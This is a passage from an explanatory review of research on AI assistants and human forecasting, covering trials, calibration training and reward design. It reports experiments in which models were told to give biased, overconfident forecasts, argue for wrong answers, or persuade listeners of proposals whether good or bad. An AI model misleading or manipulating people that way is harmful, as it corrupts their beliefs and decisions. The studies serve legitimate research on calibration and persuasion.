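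The main measure was absolute error, the distance between a person's forecast and the true figure. Because people could type any number, some forecasts were off by several orders of magnitude. To handle this, the researchers trimmed the largest and smallest 5% of errors, divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on the same question, and limited the effect of any remaining outliers. They also asked both GPT-4-Turbo assistants for their own forecasts to see how accurate those were.

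| Quantity | Superforecasting assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error, control group | Error, superforecasting group | Error, biased group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
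| Commercial flights in one day | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers posted in December | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Rubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

People with the superforecasting assistant made errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant made errors 28% smaller. The difference between these two groups, which both used GPT-4-Turbo, was not statistically significant, even though the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions.

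### Why the biased assistant helped

The Bitcoin question partly explains this. Participants had to forecast the network's "hash rate", a measure of its computing power, but some seem to have given the price of a bitcoin in dollars, which is a far smaller number. People with the biased assistant were at most half as likely to give a number that could have been the price. It isn't clear why, since both assistants gave figures of roughly the right size when asked directly, and Schoenegger and colleagues say they are also unsure. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, and the difference between them became significant. The researchers hadn't planned to drop the question, so this result needs replication.

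It is still puzzling that the people with the biased assistant also did best on the stock index and the flights. On flights, their average error was almost zero by the trial's measure, although the assistant's own forecast was 46% too high. The scale of measurement may explain this. Suppose the true number of flights was 100,000 and the control group's errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 million, because some people guessed in the millions. A forecast that is 46% too high would then be off by only 0.03 standard deviations. Someone with no idea how many planes fly in a day gains a lot from any number of roughly the right size, and little more from a more accurate one.

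Another possible explanation, according to Schoenegger and colleagues, is that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. The trial can't test this, because the control group's model was weaker and also gave no forecasts. No one forecast without an AI, so the trial doesn't show how much either assistant improved people's forecasts.

### What absolute error leaves out

Participants in the main part of the trial didn't state probabilities, so there were none to score with a proper scoring rule. The trial used absolute error, which rewards a good best guess (in theory, the median of what a person thinks possible) and ignores how sure the person is. This matters especially because the researchers instructed an assistant to be overconfident, and absolute error doesn't measure overconfidence.

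Suppose two listeners both expect the dollar to close at 92 rubles. One puts the chance that it will close above 90 at 65%, and the other, after talking to an overconfident AI, puts it at 95%. Their price forecasts have the same absolute error. But if the true chance is 65%, the second listener's expected Brier score is worse by (0.95 − 0.65)², or 0.09.

The trial used the Brier score only to rate participants' skill beforehand. Participants gave probabilities for three yes-or-no questions and guessed the other participants' average answers. The researchers classed the better half as more skilled. Each assistant helped the two halves about equally, but the skill test hardly predicted who would do well on the main questions. In the control group, the more skilled half's error was only 0.06 lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial therefore had little chance of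 showing whether AI helps weaker forecasters more.

The researchers also worried that people consulting the same AI would make similar forecasts, so that the average or median of a crowd would lose its usual advantage over individuals. The results again depend on the Bitcoin question. Across all six questions, the group medians had an average error of 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 for the superforecasting group and 0.41 for the biased group. Without the Bitcoin question, the errors were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28, so the biased group went from most accurate to least. The researchers drew no firm conclusion. With only six outcomes, the trial provides little evidence about other questions, however many people took part.

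### Persuaders in a paid quiz

In February 2025, a second team that Philipp Schoenegger helped to lead used a sample of 1,242 Americans to test an assistant that tries to change people's minds, rather than one they may ignore. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), some participants took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time. The rest were trivia and questions with an invented wrong answer, such as whether the Incas or the nonexistent "Shiamesh" had no written language.

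Some people took the quiz alone. Others chatted during each question with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Nobody yet knew the right answers to the forecasts, so "right" meant that the trend of the past two weeks would continue. This turned out to be correct for 14 of the 18 forecasts. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans each won £10 on top of a £5 fee.

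| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders, though this gap shrank by about a point with each question. Claude's messages were more than twice as long as the humans' messages.

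These figures could hide an advantage for truth, because 70.2% of people were right without any help, which left less room to improve accuracy than to reduce it. Claude corrected a net 41% of the people who would have been wrong without help and misled a net 22% of those who would have been right. For the human persuaders, the shares were 26% and 11%. By this measure, the truth was easier to argue for, as Finnveden's idea of asymmetric persuasion would require of a trustworthy AI, but a large minority still believed Claude when it was wrong.

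People seem to have done worse on forecasts than on the other questions. After Schoenegger and colleagues excluded forecasts, Claude's success rate rose from 88.6% to 94.0% when it argued for the right answer and fell from 45.7% to 40.0% when it argued for the wrong one. Since forecasts made up a third of the quiz, this implies success rates on forecasts of about 78% when Claude argued for the trend and 57% when it argued against it. People often know enough to reject a false claim about the past, but they know less that would help them judge a claim about the future.

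The quiz also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Those who took it alone averaged 66.5% and were right 70.2% of the time. Those who talked to Claude averaged 78.9% but were right about 69% of the time over both kinds of question. Talking to an AI that was wrong half the time left people no more accurate and 12 points more confident. If everyone had stated their group's average confidence as a probability, poor calibration would have added about 0.01 to the Brier score of people who talked to Claude and 0.001 to that of people working alone. These figures are rough because a scale from 0 to 100 doesn't clearly measure probability when even a guess between two answers has a 50% chance of being right.

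A few hundred participants were enough to measure the difference in accuracy between people Claude informed and people it misled. The experiment doesn't test an AI that has to work out for itself which answer to support.

### A small trial with Brier scores

Trials that apply the Brier score to forecasts people make with an AI are still rare. Ming (2026) reports one such pilot in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*. In the main study, 78 people from Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three to forecast Polymarket questions that would resolve between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams had no AI and 14 had one of four language models. Each team discussed ten questions, but every member entered a separate probability.

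Afterwards, Ming sorted the people who had an AI into three types by how they used it. Most adopted the AI's answer with little further thought. Others used it to check a guess they had already made, and a few went back and forth with it, questioning both its reasoning and their own.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
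| People who checked their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone (average) | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | | 0.035 |

On these figures, people who deferred to the AI did better than people without an AI, but worse than the AI itself. People who used it to confirm their own guesses did worse than if they had said 50% every time. Those who argued with it beat all four models. They had also scored higher beforehand on curiosity, humility and skill at taking other people's perspectives.

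There are good reasons not to rely on this ranking. Ming assigned people to work with or without an AI, but the types emerged during the study, so the nine who reasoned well with an AI might have forecast well without one. The average Brier score for all 42 people with an AI was about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 for people without one. The scores also look too uniform. The 95% interval for people without an AI runs from 0.144 to 0.150, which implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.009. With ten questions each, luck alone should have made it several times larger. Ming also excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, although a squared error can't be negative. Ming presents the pilot as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

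A side experiment gave 30 more people an AI retrained to ask questions and never give answers. Those who would probably have copied an answer scored 0.149, the same as people with no AI, which suggests that the benefit for such people had come from the AI's number. Participants disliked this assistant, rating their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10.

AI advice can also make forecasts worse. In the *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) reported an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got less accurate. Those who talked to one another became more cautious and more accurate. However, the experiment covered only one share, and the optimistic forecasts would have looked better if Nvidia's price had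 soared that month.

### When people and AI together beat either alone

An assistant can improve people's forecasts and still leave those forecasts less accurate than the AI's own. This is the usual result in other kinds of work. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* describes a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but not better than the AI alone.

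Berger, Rieger and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the studies behind that average. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's October 2026 announcement of the work, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, describes the original verdict as too pessimistic. The researchers argue that people need a chance to learn from working with the AI. If they are right, forecasting trials are unlikely to show such gains. A single session about events weeks away ends before a listener can find out whether the AI was right, so she can't learn when to trust it. A fairer test would use a series of short questions and tell people each outcome before the next conversation.

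Another option is to combine the person's and the AI's opinions with a formula. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*, from the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, reports that a statistical method weighting each side's confidence could outperform both, even on tasks where the AI was better than the person. This is useful to whoever receives the combined forecast, but it doesn't change the listener's own belief.

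### Counting the same evidence twice

A listener who combines an AI's forecast with her own may count the same evidence twice. Suppose she starts at 50% on a question, reads the news and concludes that the chance is 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. She then asks an AI, which used the same reports and also gives 75%. Its forecast adds no new evidence, so she should stay at 75%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds, gets 9 to 1, and ends at 90%. Her expected Brier score gets worse by 0.15², or 0.0225, even though the AI was accurate and honest.

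Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turn this into a general model. Each side has some pieces of evidence, and the *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person who ignores the overlap reaches the conclusion

log-odds = own log-odds + β × AI's log-odds

where β is her trust in the AI, with 1 meaning that she takes its evidence at face value. Kong and colleagues prove that a weak enough AI makes such a person less accurate whenever

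λ > 1 − β/2

With full trust, this means that she already had more than half of the AI's evidence. With half the trust, she must already have had more than three quarters of it. Mistrust therefore reduces double counting, but it also makes people's forecasts less accurate when the AI has new evidence. In the example above, a listener with β = 0.5 would end at 84% instead of 90%. That is more accurate if the AI repeated her evidence, but less accurate if the AI had found separate evidence, which would have justified 90%.

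Kong and colleagues measure how often people pick the right one of two answers, and on that measure the damage is small. By their formula, a person who is right 76% of the time and gets advice from an AI that is right 69% of the time, with 90% overlap, would drop to about 75%. The listener who goes from 75% to 90% still picks the same answer, so her accuracy on this measure doesn't change, but her Brier score gets worse. An evaluation that only counts right answers would therefore miss most of the harm that double counting does to probabilities.

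Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 answers by 315 online workers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, saw a recommendation from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but they gave the AI only about 29% of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have given it. The estimated overlap between the workers' information and the AI's was low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. These data point to too little reliance on the AI as the problem, whereas MIT's press release on WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, leads with the danger of repeated information.

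People assisted by GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, while the AI alone was right 88.4% of the time. When the two disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer in 70% of cases. In a simulation, adopting it in 92% of those cases raised accuracy to 87.7%. People assisted by Llama did about as well as Llama alone, and a similar rule would have slightly lowered their accuracy, presumably because people could spot some of the weaker model's bad reasoning. The main mistake in this experiment was ignoring a good adviser. Forecasting may be different, since a listener who follows the news and an AI that searches it will often have read the same articles.

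### Shared errors

Overlap matters because people and AI then tend to be wrong together. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of benefiting from an AI whose quality she doesn't know exactly. If its errors tend to go the opposite way from hers, she can always gain by giving it a little weight. If they tend to go the same way, she is guaranteed a gain only when

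γ < δ × (share of the variation in her own forecasts that is noise)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sides' errors that she can't rule out, and δ is the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that she is willing to assume. If half of the variation in her forecasts is noise and δ is 0.2, then γ has to be below 0.1. This limit is lower if she is a better forecaster.

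In forecasting and social-science datasets, Byun and Wilder found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder suggest training models to supply what people lack, which fits Kong and colleagues' finding that less overlap between people and the AI helps even if the AI gets no more accurate.

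Consulting several AIs may not give listeners independent advice. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found that the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work as "a single oracle with noise".

That goes too far, because Spiro measured errors as the forecast minus the outcome, 1 or 0, so each error includes the luck of the event, which is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters predict a series of coin tosses, and each typically misses the true probability of 0.5 by 0.2, independently of the other. The variance is 0.25 for the shared luck and 0.04 for each forecaster's own mistakes, so their errors would have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

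Spiro's figures also imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have been more accurate than using any one of them. The models had Brier scores of 0.161, 0.182 and 0.183. Given the reported correlations and average errors, the mean of their forecasts would have scored about 0.150. The direction of the errors is firmer evidence of a shared fault, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

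Spiro then looked for signs that these faults had spread to people. On 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the human forecasts moved towards those the models would have produced. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was not significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it measured, so this result is weak evidence that the models had no influence. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy these models, since their own forecasts were far better, with a Brier score of 0.084.

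### AI forecasters against professionals

That gap has since closed, at least for the best systems. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual skill still matters, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

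The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. In July 2026, it announced its finding in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that many of the benchmark's questions can be answered from sports databases or climate records, unlike the new and uncertain situations that clients ask about. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying market prices, and points out that forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has a stake in the matter because it sells human forecasts, but its objection about copying is fair, and it also applies to the listener score wherever a market price is available.

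The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he reversed that judgment, noting that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the current Metaculus Cup, including first. (He works with a company that makes one of them.)

An ordinary chatbot may forecast much worse than these systems. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. But most listeners aren't professionals, so the AI should be compared with the person it is talking to.

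### Deference as a source of gains

If the AI is the better forecaster, a listener can improve her score by repeating its probability. Suppose her own forecasts typically miss the true chance by 0.2 and the AI's by 0.1, with independent errors. Her errors add 0.04 to her expected Brier score, and the AI's would add 0.01, so copying the AI improves her score by 0.03. The best she could do is to give the AI's forecast 80% of the weight and her own 20%. The combined forecast's errors would add 0.008, which is only 0.002 better than copying. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, she could do no better than copy.

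In this example, nearly all the available improvement comes from deferring to the AI, so even a large gain in the listener score may come from people copying the AI's number. If the AI overstates its confidence, everyone who copies its number copies the error. The quiz takers who believed Claude's wrong answers were also deferring.

A trial can separate these effects by giving some people the AI's number without the conversation, and others the conversation without the number:

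| Group | What people get | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| A | A search engine | The starting point |
| B | The AI's probability and nothing else | B against A: the gain from deference |
| C | A conversation in which the AI gives no probability | C against A: the gain from evidence and reasoning |
| D | A conversation that includes the probability | D against B: what the conversation adds to the number |

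The developer should also score the AI's own forecasts, as Ming did. If group D does no better than the AI alone, its members' own judgment has added no accuracy. The last comparison is the hardest to make. The developer would need (2.8 × 0.04/0.002)², or 3,136, questions to have the same 80% chance as before of detecting an improvement of 0.002, even if the difference between groups had a standard deviation of only 0.04 from question to question.

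If many people defer to an AI, their average forecast could also become less accurate even as each person's score improves. Suppose 100 people's forecasts each miss the true chance by 0.2, independently and without any common bias. Their errors add a penalty of 0.04 to each person's expected Brier score but largely cancel in the group's average, which is off by only about 0.02. If everyone instead copies an AI that misses by 0.1, this penalty falls to 0.01, but the group's average is off by 0.1. Real people share many biases, so their average is rarely as good as in this example. Still, a developer would need to score the group's average separately to notice the loss, because individual scores would show only the improvement.

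## Training a model on its readers' forecasts

A developer can use readers' forecasts to train a model instead of testing a finished assistant. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) came closest to this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to write paragraphs that help readers put accurate probabilities on the answers to trivia questions. They call a model *linguistically calibrated* if its readers make calibrated forecasts. By this definition, the text can use "75%" or "I'm fairly sure", as long as readers end up with the right probability.

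### From a paragraph to a reward

1. The researchers take a question and its answer from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia.
2. Another language model turns the question into an open request, for example to describe a famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel on board a ship.
3. Llama 2 writes the paragraph.
4. A reader sees the paragraph and the original question, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
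5. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer.

For the apple barrel question, the trained model gave a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. *Treasure Island* is correct, so a reader who adopts these probabilities gives the model a reward of log 0.75, or −0.29. If the answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the reward would have been log 0.15, or −1.90.

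A model that asserts one answer gets the maximum reward of 0 when it is right. When it is wrong, the log score would be minus infinity, so Band and colleagues counted any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, which makes the worst reward −9.21. Ye and colleagues showed this kind of cap to be improper, but at this level it only affects answers that are almost impossible. Suppose there are two possible books and the first has a 75% chance of being right. Asserting the first earns −2.30 on average, while telling the reader 75% and 25% earns −0.56.

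### Teaching the model to express doubt

Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so training has to start with a model whose output sometimes includes statements of confidence. Band and colleagues created one with a method they call *summary distillation*. For each of 10,000 questions, they generated eight paragraphs with Llama 2 and used Anthropic's Claude 2 to merge them into one, with a confidence for each claim based on how many of the eight contained it. If almost all the paragraphs named the same rock band, for example, the summary might give that answer a 90% probability. They then trained Llama 2 to write such summaries directly. The method relies on the model's answers varying more when they are less likely to be correct.

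### The surrogate reader

The reinforcement learning used 768,000 paragraphs, 512 in each of 1,500 steps. Having people read them all would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at the rates Band and colleagues later paid human readers. They instead used a *surrogate reader*, a model trained to imitate the forecasts people make after reading a text. They trained it on forecasts that Claude 2 made, in place of people, after reading paragraphs about 20,000 questions.

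The surrogate has two parts, because a trivia question has no fixed list of possible answers. One model extracts every answer from the paragraph. Another gives each extracted answer a probability, and all other answers get zero.

Since the second model rates each answer separately, the probabilities needn't add up to 1. If a paragraph led it to give 100% to each of two books, Llama 2 would get the maximum reward when either was right. To prevent this, Band and colleagues added a penalty:

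reward = log(probability of the right answer) − λ × |1 − sum of all the probabilities|

Suppose the probabilities add up to 1 and the model multiplies them all by a factor *Z* greater than 1. The first term rises by log *Z* and the penalty rises by λ(*Z* − 1). Since log *Z* is less than *Z* − 1, inflating the probabilities always lowers the total if λ is greater than 1. Band and colleagues set λ to 5, so giving 100% to each of two books brings a penalty of five points.

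Another penalty discourages the model from drifting from its starting point, the version produced by summary distillation. The surrogate was trained on text from that version, so its forecasts are less reliable for text that looks very different. The penalty is 0.1 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing a given paragraph and the starting model's. If training makes a paragraph ten times as likely, the penalty is 0.23, equal to the gain from raising the reader's probability for the right answer from 50% to 63%.

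### What the training achieved

Band and colleagues compared the result with a version of Llama 2 that they had trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers, using the same questions. Each cell in this table shows accuracy, then calibration error:

| Test | Reader | Trained for correct answers | Summary distillation only | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
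| TriviaQA | People | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| *Jeopardy!* questions | Claude | 64.1%, 0.359 | 62.5%, 0.162 | 65.7%, 0.088 |
| Science exam questions | Claude | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | Claude | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | Claude | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

Accuracy is how often the answer the reader gave the highest probability was right or, for the biographies, the share of claims that were true. The model was trained only on trivia, so the last three rows test whether its calibration carries over to other subjects and tasks.

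The full training clearly beat training for correct answers, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. Band and colleagues treated every claim by the model trained for correct answers as 100% confident, so its calibration error is its share of wrong answers. Almost any sensible expression of doubt would have reduced that error. Summary distillation alone lowered the error on TriviaQA from 0.367 to 0.166, more than three quarters of the total improvement, before the model had received any reward for a reader's forecast.

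The reward itself accounts for the drop in error from 0.166 to 0.108, and for 3.8 points of accuracy. With human readers, the error fell from 0.163 to 0.116, though their 95% intervals overlap slightly. This is decent evidence that the reward worked, but its effect is much smaller than the difference in the headline comparison.

The carry-over to biomedical questions was partial. Readers were right 38.9% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.342. If nearly all of this error was overconfidence, their average confidence was about 73%. The same calculation gives about 76% for TriviaQA, where readers were right 64.7% of the time. So the model seems to have kept its usual level of confidence in a field where it was right far less often. In one case it gave a 70% chance to the wrong molecule and 10% to the right one.

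The biographies also became vaguer. Even summary distillation alone produced a larger share of true claims than training for correct answers did, which Band and colleagues attribute to a larger share of less precise claims. For example, the fully trained model used the word "certain" for the vague claim that the racing-car designer Rory Byrne had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars.

None of these tests used a proper score. Band and colleagues rejected the log score because a single reader can make the average infinitely bad, but a Brier score would have avoided that. They did check whether the low calibration error came from giving every reader the same probability, and found that readers' probabilities covered a wide range.

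### Readers without opinions

Band and colleagues told both the simulated and the human readers to ignore what they already knew. They wanted to study people who rely heavily on the model, and using trivia the reader knows nothing about is a reasonable way to do that. But this meant no reader started with a contrary opinion, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model can change anyone's mind.

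The human readers saw the right answer along with each paragraph, so they weren't really forecasting either. They reported how confident the paragraph made its top answer sound and whether that answer was right. Interpreting a text in this way is much easier than deciding whether to believe it. The researchers had tested 117 candidates and chosen 15, then removed five whose judgments stopped agreeing with Claude's. Even after that, the readers' confidence ratings for the fully trained model correlated at only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 with each other's.

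Suppose a listener gives an event a 20% chance and the AI correctly tells her 80%. A reader who follows the instructions adopts 80%, for an expected Brier score of 0.16. A real person might move only halfway, to 50%, and score 0.25. A good explanation could bring her closer to 80%, but this training gives the model no reason to provide one, because its readers in training believe the number anyway. The listener also can't ask a question or raise an objection, since she gets only one paragraph.

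### Accepting or rejecting an answer

Many AI systems sound equally sure of right and wrong answers. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, tackled this with a coarser measure of the listener's reaction. Their "speaker" model answered each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. A "listener" model then gave the probability that it would accept each answer, and the researchers counted anything above 0.66, the median, as acceptance. They ranked the possible results as follows:

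1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (equally good).
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The researchers paired better results with worse ones and trained the speaker to prefer the better ones. The listener, like Band's readers, was told to ignore its own knowledge but had difficulty doing so. The researchers therefore deleted the answer from the text, so that the listener had to judge by how the speaker sounded.

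Five people judged 79 answers from the original Mistral-7B model and 78 from the trained one, excluding questions whose answers they already knew. They accepted 32 of the original model's wrong answers and 17 of the trained model's, a reduction of 47%. They accepted 31 of the original model's right answers and 30 of the trained model's. Some of the trained model's wrong answers may have been easy to reject because it had declined to answer. In a larger automated test, it declined 25% of questions, up from 1% before training.

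The trained model also learned to convey confidence by tone. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave the right answer with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people may not enjoy working with a model that answers this way.

Whether a listener accepts an answer conveys much less than the probability she gives it. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and one reply leaves her 67% sure of it while another leaves her 99% sure. LACIE counts both as acceptance, so it ranks the replies equally whether the answer turns out right or wrong, even though their expected Brier scores are 0.211 and 0.294. It also counts 65% as rejection and 67% as acceptance, although the difference hardly matters. The method can teach a model to sound less sure when it is probably wrong, but it can't teach the model how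 sure to make its listeners.

### Learning from people's decisions

Most later work on confidence in long texts does not consider the reader. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a numerical confidence to each statement they write. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a finished answer with hedging phrases chosen to match its estimated confidence. Like *Beyond Binary Rewards*, both focus on the confidence the model expresses, and neither rewards the model for what readers then believe.

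The nearest successor kept the reader and used real people to train the surrogate. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) wanted to help people recognise AI-written text. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 short texts, half of them old Reddit posts and half AI rewrites. Each text came with a few hints from a leading language model about what to look for. The hints hardly helped people, who were right 51.3% of the time, partly because the hints tended to point to signs of human authorship even when an AI had written the text.

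Shu and colleagues trained a surrogate on these decisions to predict what share of people would answer correctly after reading a set of hints. They then trained Qwen 3.6 to write better hints. The reward was the logarithm of that predicted share, minus penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model. In a new randomized experiment, the trained model's hints raised people's accuracy to an estimated 63.8%, 8 to 13 points above the alternatives. One alternative used the same method but replaced the human decisions with about 21,000 simulated by a model, so collecting human data seems to have helped. On a second task, identifying a politician's party from a speech, people reached 61.7% accuracy, about 10 points better than with an untrained model's hints.

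This is stronger evidence than Band's that a reward based on readers can help real people, because the participants had to make their own judgments. But they answered "human" or "AI" without giving a probability, so the logarithm is applied to the share of people who choose an answer, which rewards the model for dividing them. The model writing the hints isn't told who wrote the text. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to the author being an AI. Its expected reward is highest when 70% of people answer "AI", in which case 58% of them are right on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If everyone answered "AI", 70% would be right on average. The same logarithm would be a proper listener score if it were applied to each person's own probability.

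### Rewarding a shift in belief

The same method can train a model to persuade people of anything. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to persuade a simulated listener to accept a proposal about health, money, work, education or a personal relationship. The listener was a larger model with a hidden profile, such as that of a person who resists any pressure.

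After each reply, the researchers privately asked the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader understood its worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether it was now more open to the proposal. For each question, they subtracted the listener's probability of answering "no" from its probability of answering "yes". The average, *B*, runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn is

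(*B* after the turn − *B* before the turn) / 2

As with Hanson's payments for each step, the rewards for each turn add up to the listener's last value minus the first. The researchers gave these rewards half weight, so a persuader that moves the listener from −1 to 0.7 earns 0.85, whether the proposal is good or bad. They also added a larger reward at the end, from +3 for full acceptance to −3 for rejection, and another model's rating of the persuader's strategy.

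The trained model won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for a model trained only on the rewards at the end and 25.8% for the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu and colleagues tested the trained model only on other language models, so its effect on people is unknown. The model learned to ask first what worried the listener and then offer concrete plans, as a good adviser might.

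A developer could turn this into a listener score by asking the simulated listener after each turn for the probability that a question resolves yes, and rewarding the model for improvement in the listener's Brier score. The rest of the system could stay the same, except that the developer would have to wait for the outcome or use questions about the past.

### One outcome per question

The outcome is also a noisy measure of how good a forecast was. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the AI tries two conversations, one leaving the listener's forecast at 80% and the other at 70%. The first conversation's Brier score is better by 0.05 if the event happens and worse by 0.15 if it doesn't. So on one such question in five, training pushes the AI towards the worse conversation, three times as hard as it pushes towards the better one on the other four. The difference between the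 scores favours the first conversation by only 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) ran into this problem in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, when they trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during an NFL game. Rewarding the model based on which team won didn't work. They attribute this to noise in the outcomes, and found that training on them also corrupted the model's written reasoning.

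To fix this, they rewarded the model for matching a frequency instead of a single outcome. They estimated the frequency from how often teams in a similar situation had gone on to win past games. They also kept the training from altering the model's reasoning, either by having it answer directly or by applying the updates only to the final forecast. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training.

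In the example above, a rate estimated from 100 similar past events would have a standard error of 0.04. The average advantage of the better conversation would still be 0.01, but its standard deviation would fall from 0.08 to 0.008.

The drawback is that the model learns only what the past cases have in common. Suppose teams in a certain position win 80% of the time, but this team's quarterback has just been injured and its true chance is 60%. A model that correctly leaves the listener at 60% gets a penalty of 0.04, while one that ignores the injury and leaves the listener at 80% gets none. Singh and colleagues found that their model scored no better than a simple table of past results, and that the market's forecasts remained slightly better because they reflected live information from the game. Many questions people ask an AI, such as whether a particular government will fall, also have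 too few close precedents for a reliable rate.

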